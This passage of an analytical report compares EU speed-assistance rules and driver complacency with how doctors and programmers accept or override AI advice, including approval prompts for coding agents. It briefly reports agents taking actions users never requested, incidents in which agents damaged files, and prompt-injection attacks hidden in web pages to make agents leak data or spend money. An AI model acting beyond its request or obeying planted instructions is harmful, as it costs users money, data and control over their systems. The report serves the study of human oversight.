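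The annex also makes it harder for researchers to collect their own evidence from ordinary cars. ISA may not continuously record, keep or transmit data about specific occasions when the car exceeded the limit, except as needed for it to work, for the required reports or under other vehicle rules. This helps prevent the data from being used to report drivers for speeding, and without that protection more drivers might switch ISA off. But it also means researchers cannot download two years of warnings from a car, and would need volunteers willing to have a separate logger.

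### Speeds and crashes since July 2024

Road deaths in the EU have fallen since the mandate began to take effect, but the fall provides almost no evidence about ISA's effect. The European Commission, in *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026), puts the number of people who died in road crashes in 2024 at 19,900, which is 440 fewer than in 2023, a drop of about 2 per cent. Deaths had fallen by 12 per cent since 2019, or roughly 2.5 per cent a year, so the drop in 2024 was no larger than average.

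A large effect on road deaths would have been surprising so soon, because the requirement covered all new cars for only the second half of 2024 and most cars on the road were older. Suppose cars with ISA accounted for 5 per cent of all driving that year. Rzeczpospolita cites ETSC's estimate that general use of ISA, even with an override, could eventually reduce road deaths by 20 per cent. At that rate, ISA would have prevented about 1 per cent of deaths in 2024, or 200. At the lowest estimate for visual advice, 5 per cent, it would have prevented about 50. Ordinary changes in traffic, weather and policing could easily hide either number.

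The Commission's report lists ISA among requirements with "significant potential to improve safety", which is a forecast rather than a result. It also says that in many countries compliance with speed limits is below 50 per cent on city roads. That leaves plenty of speeding for ISA to prevent, but national averages cannot show whether drivers of new cars are speeding less.

Manufacturers have offered more encouraging figures, but the evidence behind them is weaker. *ADAS ‘prevents accidents’ for almost half of UK VW LCV drivers* (Leggett, 2026) reports a survey by Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles in which 45 per cent of UK van drivers said that driver aids had helped them avoid at least one accident in 2025. Drivers cannot know how many of those accidents would have happened, and Volkswagen has an interest in the result because it sells the vans. The drivers most often credited parking sensors,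 which mainly prevent bumps at walking pace.

The phased introduction of the EU rule offers a better way to measure the effect. Until July 2024 only newly approved models had to have ISA, so researchers could compare insurance claims for new cars with and without it, allowing for differences between their owners and for older models that had ISA anyway. They could also compare claims for a single model before and after it gained ISA, or use roadside cameras and registration records to compare the speeds of cars with and without ISA on the same street.

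Even this comparison would have trouble isolating ISA's effect. The same EU law introduced other safety features, including lane-keeping assistance, on the same timetable, and any of them might explain a fall in claims. Speed data would be more informative, since ISA is the only one of these features designed to keep drivers within the limit. Researchers would still need to know which cars had ISA on at the time, or they could conclude that it does not work when drivers had switched it off.

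## Do drivers rely on speed assistance too much?

Drivers who leave ISA on may become complacent, checking too little because they assume the system is right. The few relevant studies suggest that drivers still slow down for hazards they can see, but that some stop keeping track of the speed limit.

### Three forms of complacency

Some drivers might treat the limit as a target, driving at 80 km/h in fog in an 80 km/h zone because no warning sounds. In 1991 the Dutch road safety institute SWOV raised a similar concern about speed limiters on heavy vehicles, that drivers might take the device's enforcement of the limit as permission to drive at the limit wherever it applied. If ISA has this effect, drivers with it would go faster than drivers without it when conditions call for a speed below the limit.

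Other drivers might stop reading signs. This would not affect their speed while the display was right, but they would not know the limit if it went blank or they borrowed an older car without one.

Drivers might also accept a displayed limit that is too high. If they do, drivers with ISA should go faster than drivers without it on a street where the limit is 30 km/h and the display shows 50. Even a driver who has read the sign can decide to trust the display instead. A driver who sees both numbers and picks the one that suits them is not complacent, but researchers could not distinguish the two cases from a speed log.

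### Fog, congestion and black ice

SWOV used a driving simulator to study how ISA affects driving in fog and congestion. According to the driver safety company eDriving, drivers stayed below the speed limit in these conditions with or without ISA, and drove no faster with it.

The result counts against the idea that the limit becomes a target, but it is hard to say how strongly because eDriving gives neither the number of participants nor the type of ISA. If there were 30 drivers, and the effect of ISA on their speed varied between them with a standard deviation of 6 km/h, the margin of error would be just over 2 km/h, so the study could miss a small rise in speed. The type of ISA matters because a driver can rest a foot on a resisting pedal and let the car settle at the limit, whereas a warning system gives no such cue below the limit. Complacency may also take months to develop, so a simulator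 session may be too short to show it.

Drivers who go no faster than before can still be going too fast for fog. SWOV cites another simulator study in which drivers slowed down in fog, but often too little to react in time to a braking car or a pedestrian crossing suddenly.

SWOV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2015) lists 12 studies of ISA and speed. Only one, a study of driving on icy roads, found that average speed rose. The system advised a speed below the general limit, but drivers with ISA still went faster on average than those without it, perhaps because the advised speed was higher than the one they would have chosen themselves.

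Peltola and Kulmala report in *Weather related Intelligent Speed Adaption* that fewer cars ran off the road even though journeys took less time, so the faster driving was not necessarily more dangerous. The University of Leeds' *Weather related intelligent speed adaptation* (1998) describes what seems to be the same experiment, with British and Finnish drivers, in which ISA automatically slowed the car on slippery stretches. Drivers may have gone faster elsewhere because they trusted the car to slow down for ice. If so, relying on it was reasonable as long as the system detected the ice. On a real road, a system that missed one icy patch could leave a driver crossing it faster than they would have without ISA.

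The difference between fog and black ice may explain why the two studies disagree. Drivers can see fog and judge it for themselves, but black ice is hard to detect, so they have more reason to depend on the system.

Average speeds fell in the other 11 studies, but some drivers may still have treated the limit as a target. Suppose that on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, half of the drivers would normally do 56 and the other half 44. If everyone does 49 with ISA, the average falls from 50 to 49, but half of the drivers are now going 5 km/h faster. Speeds also became less varied in all ten studies that measured this, which could be because fast drivers slowed down, slow drivers sped up, or both. To find out which, researchers would have to report separately on drivers who used to stay well below the limit.

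### Losing track of the limit

A Dutch trial with serious traffic offenders provides the clearest evidence that drivers pay less attention to limits. Some participants had speed control, and others had a warning that turned into a speed limiter if they kept speeding. SWOV reports that both systems greatly reduced speeding over three months, but that participants became "much less alert on speed limits".

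They also said that they anticipated more and tailgated less. If so, they may have been paying more attention to the traffic and less to the signs, which could be beneficial as long as the system is right. The Lund drivers paid less attention to signs inside the city and more outside it, where they could choose whether to use the pedal. They seem to have adjusted their attention according to where they had help.

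This trade-off is worse if the limits are often wrong. Van der Pas, whose 2012 study SWOV cites for the offender trial, thought that Dutch maps at the time had the correct limit for only 70 to 90 per cent of the road length. If the trial's map was no better, the participants became less alert while using a system that was wrong on at least a tenth of the network. But they had committed serious traffic offences, and may have paid less attention to limits than other drivers even before the trial.

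Evidence on whether drivers accept a displayed limit that is too high is even more indirect. In 2007 SWOV tested warning ISA in a simulator on roads with more or less credible limits, meaning limits that did or did not match the look of the road. ISA reduced speeds most where the limit was least credible, so drivers were evidently willing to follow the system even when the road suggested a different speed. This is useful when the system is right, but it suggests that drivers' own judgment of the road may not protect them well when the system is wrong. The experiment did not test this directly, and drivers may be less willing to question a wrong limit that lets them go faster than one that holds them back.

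### Closer following and smaller gaps

Some studies have found that ISA makes other parts of driving riskier. SWOV's fact sheet cites evidence that drivers using ISA follow more closely, brake later and accept smaller gaps when merging.

Frustration may explain more of the riskier driving with ISA than complacency does. Comte (2001), in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, found that drivers in a simulator followed other cars less safely and accepted riskier gaps. They were also more frustrated with mandatory ISA and felt they were losing time, which Comte suggests may explain the change. A driver who squeezes into a small gap to make up time does so deliberately. Late braking fits complacency better, since a driver who has handed over part of the task may react more slowly, but it could also come from impatience.

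*Could Intelligent Speed Adaptation make overtaking unsafe?* (Jamson, Chorlton and Carsten, 2012) appears to describe the British project's overtaking experiment. The experiment simulated a rural road where some stretches had an extra lane for protected overtaking, and ISA was switched on in half of the scenarios. Drivers were reluctant to overtake with mandatory ISA, which also looks like a reaction to losing speed they wanted. The EU's version of ISA removes much of that cause by always letting drivers override it.

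Estimates of how many lives ISA could save usually leave out such changes. Carsten and Tate estimated in 2005 that advisory ISA with fixed limits could prevent 18 per cent of fatal crashes if every vehicle had it and drivers did not otherwise change their behaviour. If r is the proportion by which riskier driving raises the number of remaining fatal crashes, the benefit disappears when

(1 − 0.18) × (1 + r) = 1,

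or when r is about 22 per cent. For mandatory speed control, which they estimated could prevent 37 per cent, r would have to be about 59 per cent. Smaller increases could still remove a good part of the benefit. Following distances and gaps in a simulator do not translate easily into a value for r, so the studies show a possible cost without showing how large it is.

### When the perceived limit sets the cruise control

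Complacency becomes more dangerous when the car uses the perceived speed limit to control its own speed. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. In some cars it can also take its speed from the perceived limit, and Euro NCAP now rewards this. The next table compares how a wrong limit affects three designs if the driver does nothing.

| Design | Limit read too low | Limit read too high |
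|---|---|---|
| Warning | False warning; speed unchanged | No warning; speed unchanged |
| Speed control | Car slows down | Car goes faster only if the driver presses the pedal |
| Cruise control linked to the limit | Car slows down | Car speeds up by itself |

A driver who does nothing after a warning keeps their own speed, but linked cruise control follows a wrong speed limit unless the driver intervenes. The driver has to notice the mistake, decide that the car is wrong and brake or accelerate, probably with no foot on either pedal.

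Suppose a car is passing a school at the legal limit of 30 km/h when its ISA system wrongly detects a limit of 50. If the cruise control accelerates at a gentle 1 metre per second squared and the driver takes 3 seconds to react, the car will travel about 30 metres and reach about 41 km/h, with nearly twice the kinetic energy it had at 30. ISA cannot warn the driver, because the warning and the cruise control use the same wrong limit.

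If speed assistance applies a limit that is too low, the car can slow suddenly and risk being hit from behind. The owner who told Day and colleagues about suddenly slowing from 70 to 50 mph would have lost about 9 metres per second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed difference multiplied by the reaction time, or about 13 metres. A car following half a second behind at 70 mph has a gap of less than 16 metres, so it would come within about 2 metres of the car in front. The driver behind bears much of the risk and cannot see what caused the braking.

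In the Belgian test, Tesla's supervised driving system often showed 30 km/h limits as 50, so the error near the school is realistic. That system does much more than cruise control, but it has the same weakness when it acts on a wrong limit. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) mentions a letter in which a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the software's Europe-wide rollout unless Tesla disabled its ability to exceed legal speed limits. Making the car obey the limit it displays would not be enough, because on a street where it shows 30 as 50, it could obey the displayed limit and still break the legal one.

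SWOV's fog study is also less reassuring for cars with linked cruise control. If the drivers in that study were choosing their speed with the pedal, they could slow down by easing off. Linked cruise control uses the limit the car perceives as its target speed, so the driver has to step in whenever fog or a bend requires a lower speed.

Carmakers could require drivers to confirm each new limit before the cruise control adopts it. If a driver missed the prompt, the speed would not change. But drivers who are shown the right limit nine times in ten may soon confirm every prompt without looking, especially if the new limit is higher.

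### Why complacency is harder to see

A car can log when a driver deliberately switches ISA off, and the driver can report it in a survey. Failure to read a sign is harder to measure, because a driver who missed the sign does not know there was anything to report, and the car cannot detect where the driver was looking unless it has a camera for that purpose.

Complacent and careful drivers also behave the same way most of the time. If the display correctly shows 50, a driver who reads the signs and one who trusts the car may both do 50. The difference affects their speed only where the display is wrong. Thatcham's BMW showed the wrong limit for 1.6 per cent of the distance. If half of those limits were too high, drivers who accepted them could be identified on only about 8 km in every 1,000. Even there, the manufacturers' reports under the EU rule would count drivers who followed the displayed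 limit as compliant.

Surveys of experts cannot show whether drivers rely on speed assistance too much. In July 2026, Reuters reported on a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, 30 per cent of whom considered misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance the leading cause of safety problems in mobility. Two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do, which could well encourage complacency. But the survey, which the brake maker Brembo financed, covered driver assistance in general and recorded opinions rather than drivers' behaviour.

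The many figures on drivers switching ISA off therefore do not show that disuse is a bigger problem than complacency. To measure complacency, researchers could let people drive with ISA for several weeks, then have them pass a clear 30 sign on a closed or simulated road while the display shows 50. A comparison group would drive past the same sign without ISA. Eye tracking would show whether drivers with ISA had missed the sign or had seen it but trusted the display. Each driver would have to encounter only a few errors, because people who notice one are likely to look for the next.

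### Do frequent errors keep drivers alert?

Passingham of Which? suggested that even a mistaken system makes people drive more consciously. The laboratory experiment by Dixon and colleagues gives this some support, because students whose alert often gave false alarms seemed to go back to watching the gauge themselves. The Dutch offender trial is evidence against it if the trial's map was as unreliable as others of the time. Errors may also keep drivers alert only by making them give up on ISA, which then can't help them when they overlook a sign.

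If errors do keep drivers alert, a car that identifies speed limits more accurately could in principle be less safe, because safety depends on the number of errors multiplied by the share that drivers fail to notice. In the hypothetical cases below, the car's errors always put the limit too high.

| Car and driver | Errors per 100 changes of limit | Share unnoticed | Errors unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
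| Poor system, very alert driver | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Poor system, fairly alert driver | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Good system, driver who never checks | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If drivers stop checking altogether, the better system halves the number of unnoticed errors for the fairly alert driver but doubles it for the very alert one. Cutting errors to a tenth is certain to help anyone who now misses more than a tenth of them. Many drivers probably do, given how easily people miss signs, so better accuracy should usually be worth some loss of attention. The trade-off is less favourable with linked cruise control, because each unnoticed error can change the car's speed.

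A bigger worry is that manufacturers may not reduce all errors equally. Owners complain about false warnings but seldom find out about missed ones. Suppose a car gets the speed limit wrong at ten of every 100 changes, five times too low and five times too high, and an update removes four of the low errors and one of the high ones. Its event-based accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent. The driver hears a fifth as many false warnings and has much less reason to keep checking the signs, but four of the five errors that could let them speed without knowing it remain.

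## How people override or accept AI advice in hospitals and software work

Researchers have seldom shown drivers a wrong speed limit on purpose, but they have shown doctors wrong diagnoses and asked programmers to approve dangerous commands. How often people accept bad advice is therefore easier to measure in hospitals and software work than in cars. Hospitals have also long used software that checks prescriptions as doctors enter them and gives warnings much as ISA does.

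### Alerts about prescriptions

Prescribing software compares each prescription with the patient's record and shows an alert if the drug might be dangerous, for instance because of an allergy or another drug the patient takes. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

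Part of this spread comes from the studies' different criteria for an appropriate override. The type of alert also matters, as Nanji and colleagues found in one of the 23 studies. All figures are percentages.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4 | 92 |
| Kidney function | 78.0 | 12 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2 | 12 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6 | 82 |

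Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but if the reviewed overrides were typical, they wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts and only 6 of every 100 allergy alerts. Override rates alone therefore don't show how useful an alert is. The hospital would do well to cut back the allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney alerts. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

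The number of alerts helps explain the high override rates. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 38 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for outpatients and 323 for every 100 for inpatients. Staff overrode 95 per cent of all alerts, and more than a third of these overrides had no recorded reason.

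Many drug alerts are correct but of no use to the doctor. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of them marked as severe, and found the content of 82.7 per cent appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3 per cent of 382 alerts were clinically relevant to the patient. The second study deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so its figure is lower than a typical one. Still, a warning about combining two drugs can be correct in general but add nothing new for a doctor whose patient has taken both for years. Doctors may override a correct alert because they think the danger is already under control, whereas drivers who override a correct speed warning usually want to go faster.

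Prescribers respond differently when an alert contains information that is new to them. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, prescribers accepted 63 per cent of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. They accepted only 40 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but the counts imply that they accepted 96 per cent when the patient had not. Removing trivial alerts seems to have less effect on its own. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors at American practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts still accepted only 40 per cent of the rest.

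How hard an alert is to dismiss also matters, as with ISA. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they applied to and warnings stopped 54.2 per cent. Reminders stopped only about 1 per cent, so few that they were hardly worth showing. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difference isn't due only to how hard each was to dismiss.

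### When doctors get a wrong diagnosis from AI

Drug alerts interrupt doctors after they have made a decision, whereas large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply the decision. Doctors often accept a model's decision when it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent in the other group. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent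 in the other group.

Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had access to it, so the trial shows the harm from wrong advice but not whether the physicians would have done better without any advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

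In 48 cases the physicians had been right and the assistant wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations can make wrong advice more dangerous. However, the numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated the sources after seeing the answer. Those who were already half convinced may have read the sources generously, which would make their ratings partly a result of being persuaded rather than the cause.

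The assistant was about as accurate as a good ISA system. It was right on about 88 per cent of the questions that three physicians rated, while Thatcham's BMW was right after 90 per cent of speed limit changes. Yet the physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the assistant contradicted it. Drivers seem unlikely to defer that often when they have read an 80 sign and the dashboard shows 50.

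Fluent explanations may account for some of this difference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. For the public, the tool's explanations improved accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy stayed about the same, but they deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, so they may have resisted wrong advice better than doctors whose software shows its answer straight away.

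But people also accept wrong advice that comes without any explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors more deferential, but found no study that had tested this directly. Its clearest estimate of deference comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one they saw a suggested category on a standard scale, but no explanation, and the suggestion supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

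A radiologist shown a category on a scale gets no more explanation than a driver shown a number on a dashboard. The main difference was that the radiologists had no equivalent of a road sign to check the advice against.

Professionals do not always defer, though. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people working in dermatology kept 85 per cent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 10 per cent of the time. Their resistance to bad advice is less impressive given that they also rejected most good advice. Chanda and colleagues' physicians, when wrong, adopted the AI's correct answer 64 per cent of the time. The studies used different tasks and tools, so it is unclear why the two groups differed so much.

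People can reject correct advice and accept wrong advice in the same experiment. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice that was correct 75 per cent of the time. They overrode 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better at rejecting advice when it was wrong. A richer display led people to agree more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Compared with the plainest display, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but the share of wrong advice that people caught fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent.

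### Agents that ask before they act

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software work, originally required the user's approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Approval prompts give users a chance to stop dangerous actions, but they also interrupt many safe ones.

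Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it would measure. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

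Anthropic also ran the same commands past a classifier, an AI system that decides whether an action is safe. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human check would have raised the total blocked to 943, and 110 would still have got through.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping.

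Users take more care over plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the agent's proposed work in terms users can compare with their request, and they see far fewer plans than commands. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. How closely they watched the agent depended on risk and trust, but also on time and fatigue.

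As people gain experience with an AI agent, they choose to see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

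That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. More interruptions therefore do not necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some of them may have trusted it more from the start.

Many users switch off the prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. That figure, like the 46 per cent of drivers in the Which? survey, includes people who did it only once. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

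*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. The reports show how approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

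In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking users for approval by default on most of its subscription plans. In "auto mode", the classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions by hand again. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

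Letting users set rules in advance is another option, but it did not help in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action. For another, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

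| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though this can't be confirmed from the study. Yan also recruited some of that group later, without random assignment. People may also have approved some unrequested actions because they wanted them, such as buying travel insurance for 12 dollars.

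### Five differences from speed assistance

The next table compares ISA with the three kinds of advice on five points.

| | ISA | Drug alerts | AI diagnoses | Agents' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it come? | When the car exceeds the perceived speed limit | Up to several per drug ordered | Once per case, often on request | Up to hundreds a day |
| Can the person check it? | Usually, by reading a sign | Often, from the patient's record | Only with expertise and time | A plan, yes; a long code change, hardly |
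| How soon does an error show? | Within seconds for a false warning; perhaps never for a missed one | Often never | After days or years | At once if a test fails; much later for a hidden flaw |
| Who bears the cost of an error? | The driver and other road users | The patient | The patient | The user, an employer or customers |
| Does the person want what it serves? | Not always | Yes, but they may see no danger | Yes | Yes, though the prompt delays it |

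Frequent warnings and prompts wear people down in all these settings, but the effect depends on which response lets them continue. Drivers ignore the warning, doctors override the alert, and programmers click "approve". Ignoring and overriding look like distrust while approving looks like trust, although people in all three groups may have stopped reading. Approving a dangerous command is overacceptance of the agent and also disuse of the prompt meant to protect the user.

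Danger is also rare in each case, so most interruptions are unnecessary, as they are for a careful driver with ISA. Because almost no actions need to be stopped, better accuracy helps only to a limited extent.

The biggest difference between AI advice and ISA is that AI advice is harder to check. A driver can compare the dashboard with a sign at a glance. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from a Claude Code user triggers on average about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and users make only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Few people would check all of that each time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to automated advice more as it becomes harder to verify.

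People who cannot check advice beforehand may still learn from its mistakes if they find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers found no advantage for the reliable AI.

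Participants' reliance also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. A driver often gets such evidence at the next speed limit sign, whereas doctors may never learn that a patient they sent home had a different disease. Programmers are in between, because a failed test exposes some errors immediately, but code with a security flaw can pass every test.

There is much less evidence on how the consequences of errors affect people's response to advice. A false speed warning mostly annoys the driver, who then has a strong reason to complain or switch it off. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient, and the doctor who accepts it may feel no immediate effect. That could lead doctors to accept advice too readily, but they also care about patients and fear blame. None of the experiments on wrong diagnoses varied who would be harmed, and in Anthropic's test an error would have harmed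 nobody.

A driver in a hurry has a motive to reject ISA's advice to slow down, even when it is correct. A doctor looking for a diagnosis wants an answer and has no such motive to reject the one an AI offers. This difference may be the main reason why ISA appears to produce more disuse and AI more overacceptance. Drivers can also easily see when ISA is wrong, while people who ask a chatbot for something may have no means of judging what they get.

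### What would reverse the pattern

If this explanation is right, drivers should accept wrong limits more readily on roads with few signs, after a long period without errors, or when the wrong limit lets them go faster. Linking the limit to cruise control should strengthen the effect. The mammogram experiment had two of these conditions. It began with a run of correct suggestions, and the later ones were not easy to check. Even experts accepted many errors.

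People are probably more likely to resist AI advice when they are experts, form their own view first, and soon learn whether the advice was right. They are also probably more likely to resist it when it interrupts them. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya use an AI tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. According to OpenAI, a green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician may choose to view, and a red pop-up requires attention before the clinician can continue. If red pop-ups became common and were usually unnecessary, clinicians would probably dismiss them as they do many drug alerts, even if the text was well written.

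Resisting AI advice more often is useful only if people do it selectively. Telling people that an AI makes mistakes may make them reject more of its advice, right or wrong, as the dermatology professionals did. Quick feedback has better support, because participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments kept following the reliable adviser but stopped following the unreliable one.

### Is speed assistance a good model?

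ISA is a useful model because researchers can establish the legal limit cheaply, and so distinguish wrong advice from correct advice that drivers dislike. To make the same distinction, hospitals have to pay pharmacists to review records one at a time, and even experts may disagree about a diagnosis. Studies of ISA could therefore test ideas much faster and on far more people, for example whether a silent sign preserves trust better than a sound.

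Some lessons already apply to permission prompts and drug alerts. Override counts need to be compared with an independent record of the right decision, as the kidney and allergy alerts show. People who find a check tiresome turn it off in advance, in the driveway or at the start of a coding session, so they don't have it when they need it. Making a warning harder to dismiss can also work, but it does more harm when the warning is wrong.

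The comparison with ISA is weakest for advice that supplies an answer. Drivers who reject ISA's limit still know how to drive and can read the next sign. A person who rejects an AI agent's 2,400-word answer has to do the work themselves, and may have used the agent because they couldn't. Rejecting the advice is therefore much harder, and someone who suspects a mistake may still let it pass.

ISA also cannot present an argument for the speed limit it shows, so when the limit is wrong, drivers don't have to spend time working out why the argument is bad. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with an AI persuaded people much more than a line that only stated its answer.

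Another difference from a car misreading a dirty sign is that people can cause an agent's errors on purpose, for example by hiding instructions in a web page to make it leak data or spend money. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, such attacks succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automated review of its actions, and in none of 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode. An attacker who needs human approval will try to make the request look routine. Drivers gradually learn where their car misreads signs, but similar experience with an agent offers little protection against an attacker who can change the trick each time.

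Lessons from ISA therefore apply better to permission prompts and drug alerts than to AI diagnoses. Carmakers can help drivers a lot by making false warnings rarer and less irritating, because drivers already have a way to tell when the car is wrong. A doctor reading a fluent but mistaken diagnosis may not be irritated by it, and needs a reason to doubt it.

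## Human oversight in the EU AI Act compared with the speed assistance rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. This duty does not cover ISA, even in a car that reads signs with AI, because vehicle safety law is one of several product laws that mostly apply in place of the Act. The EU intends to add similar requirements to these laws in due course. The ISA rule sets precise requirements for a single device with a single task, while the AI Act has to cover many kinds of advice.

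### What Article 14 requires

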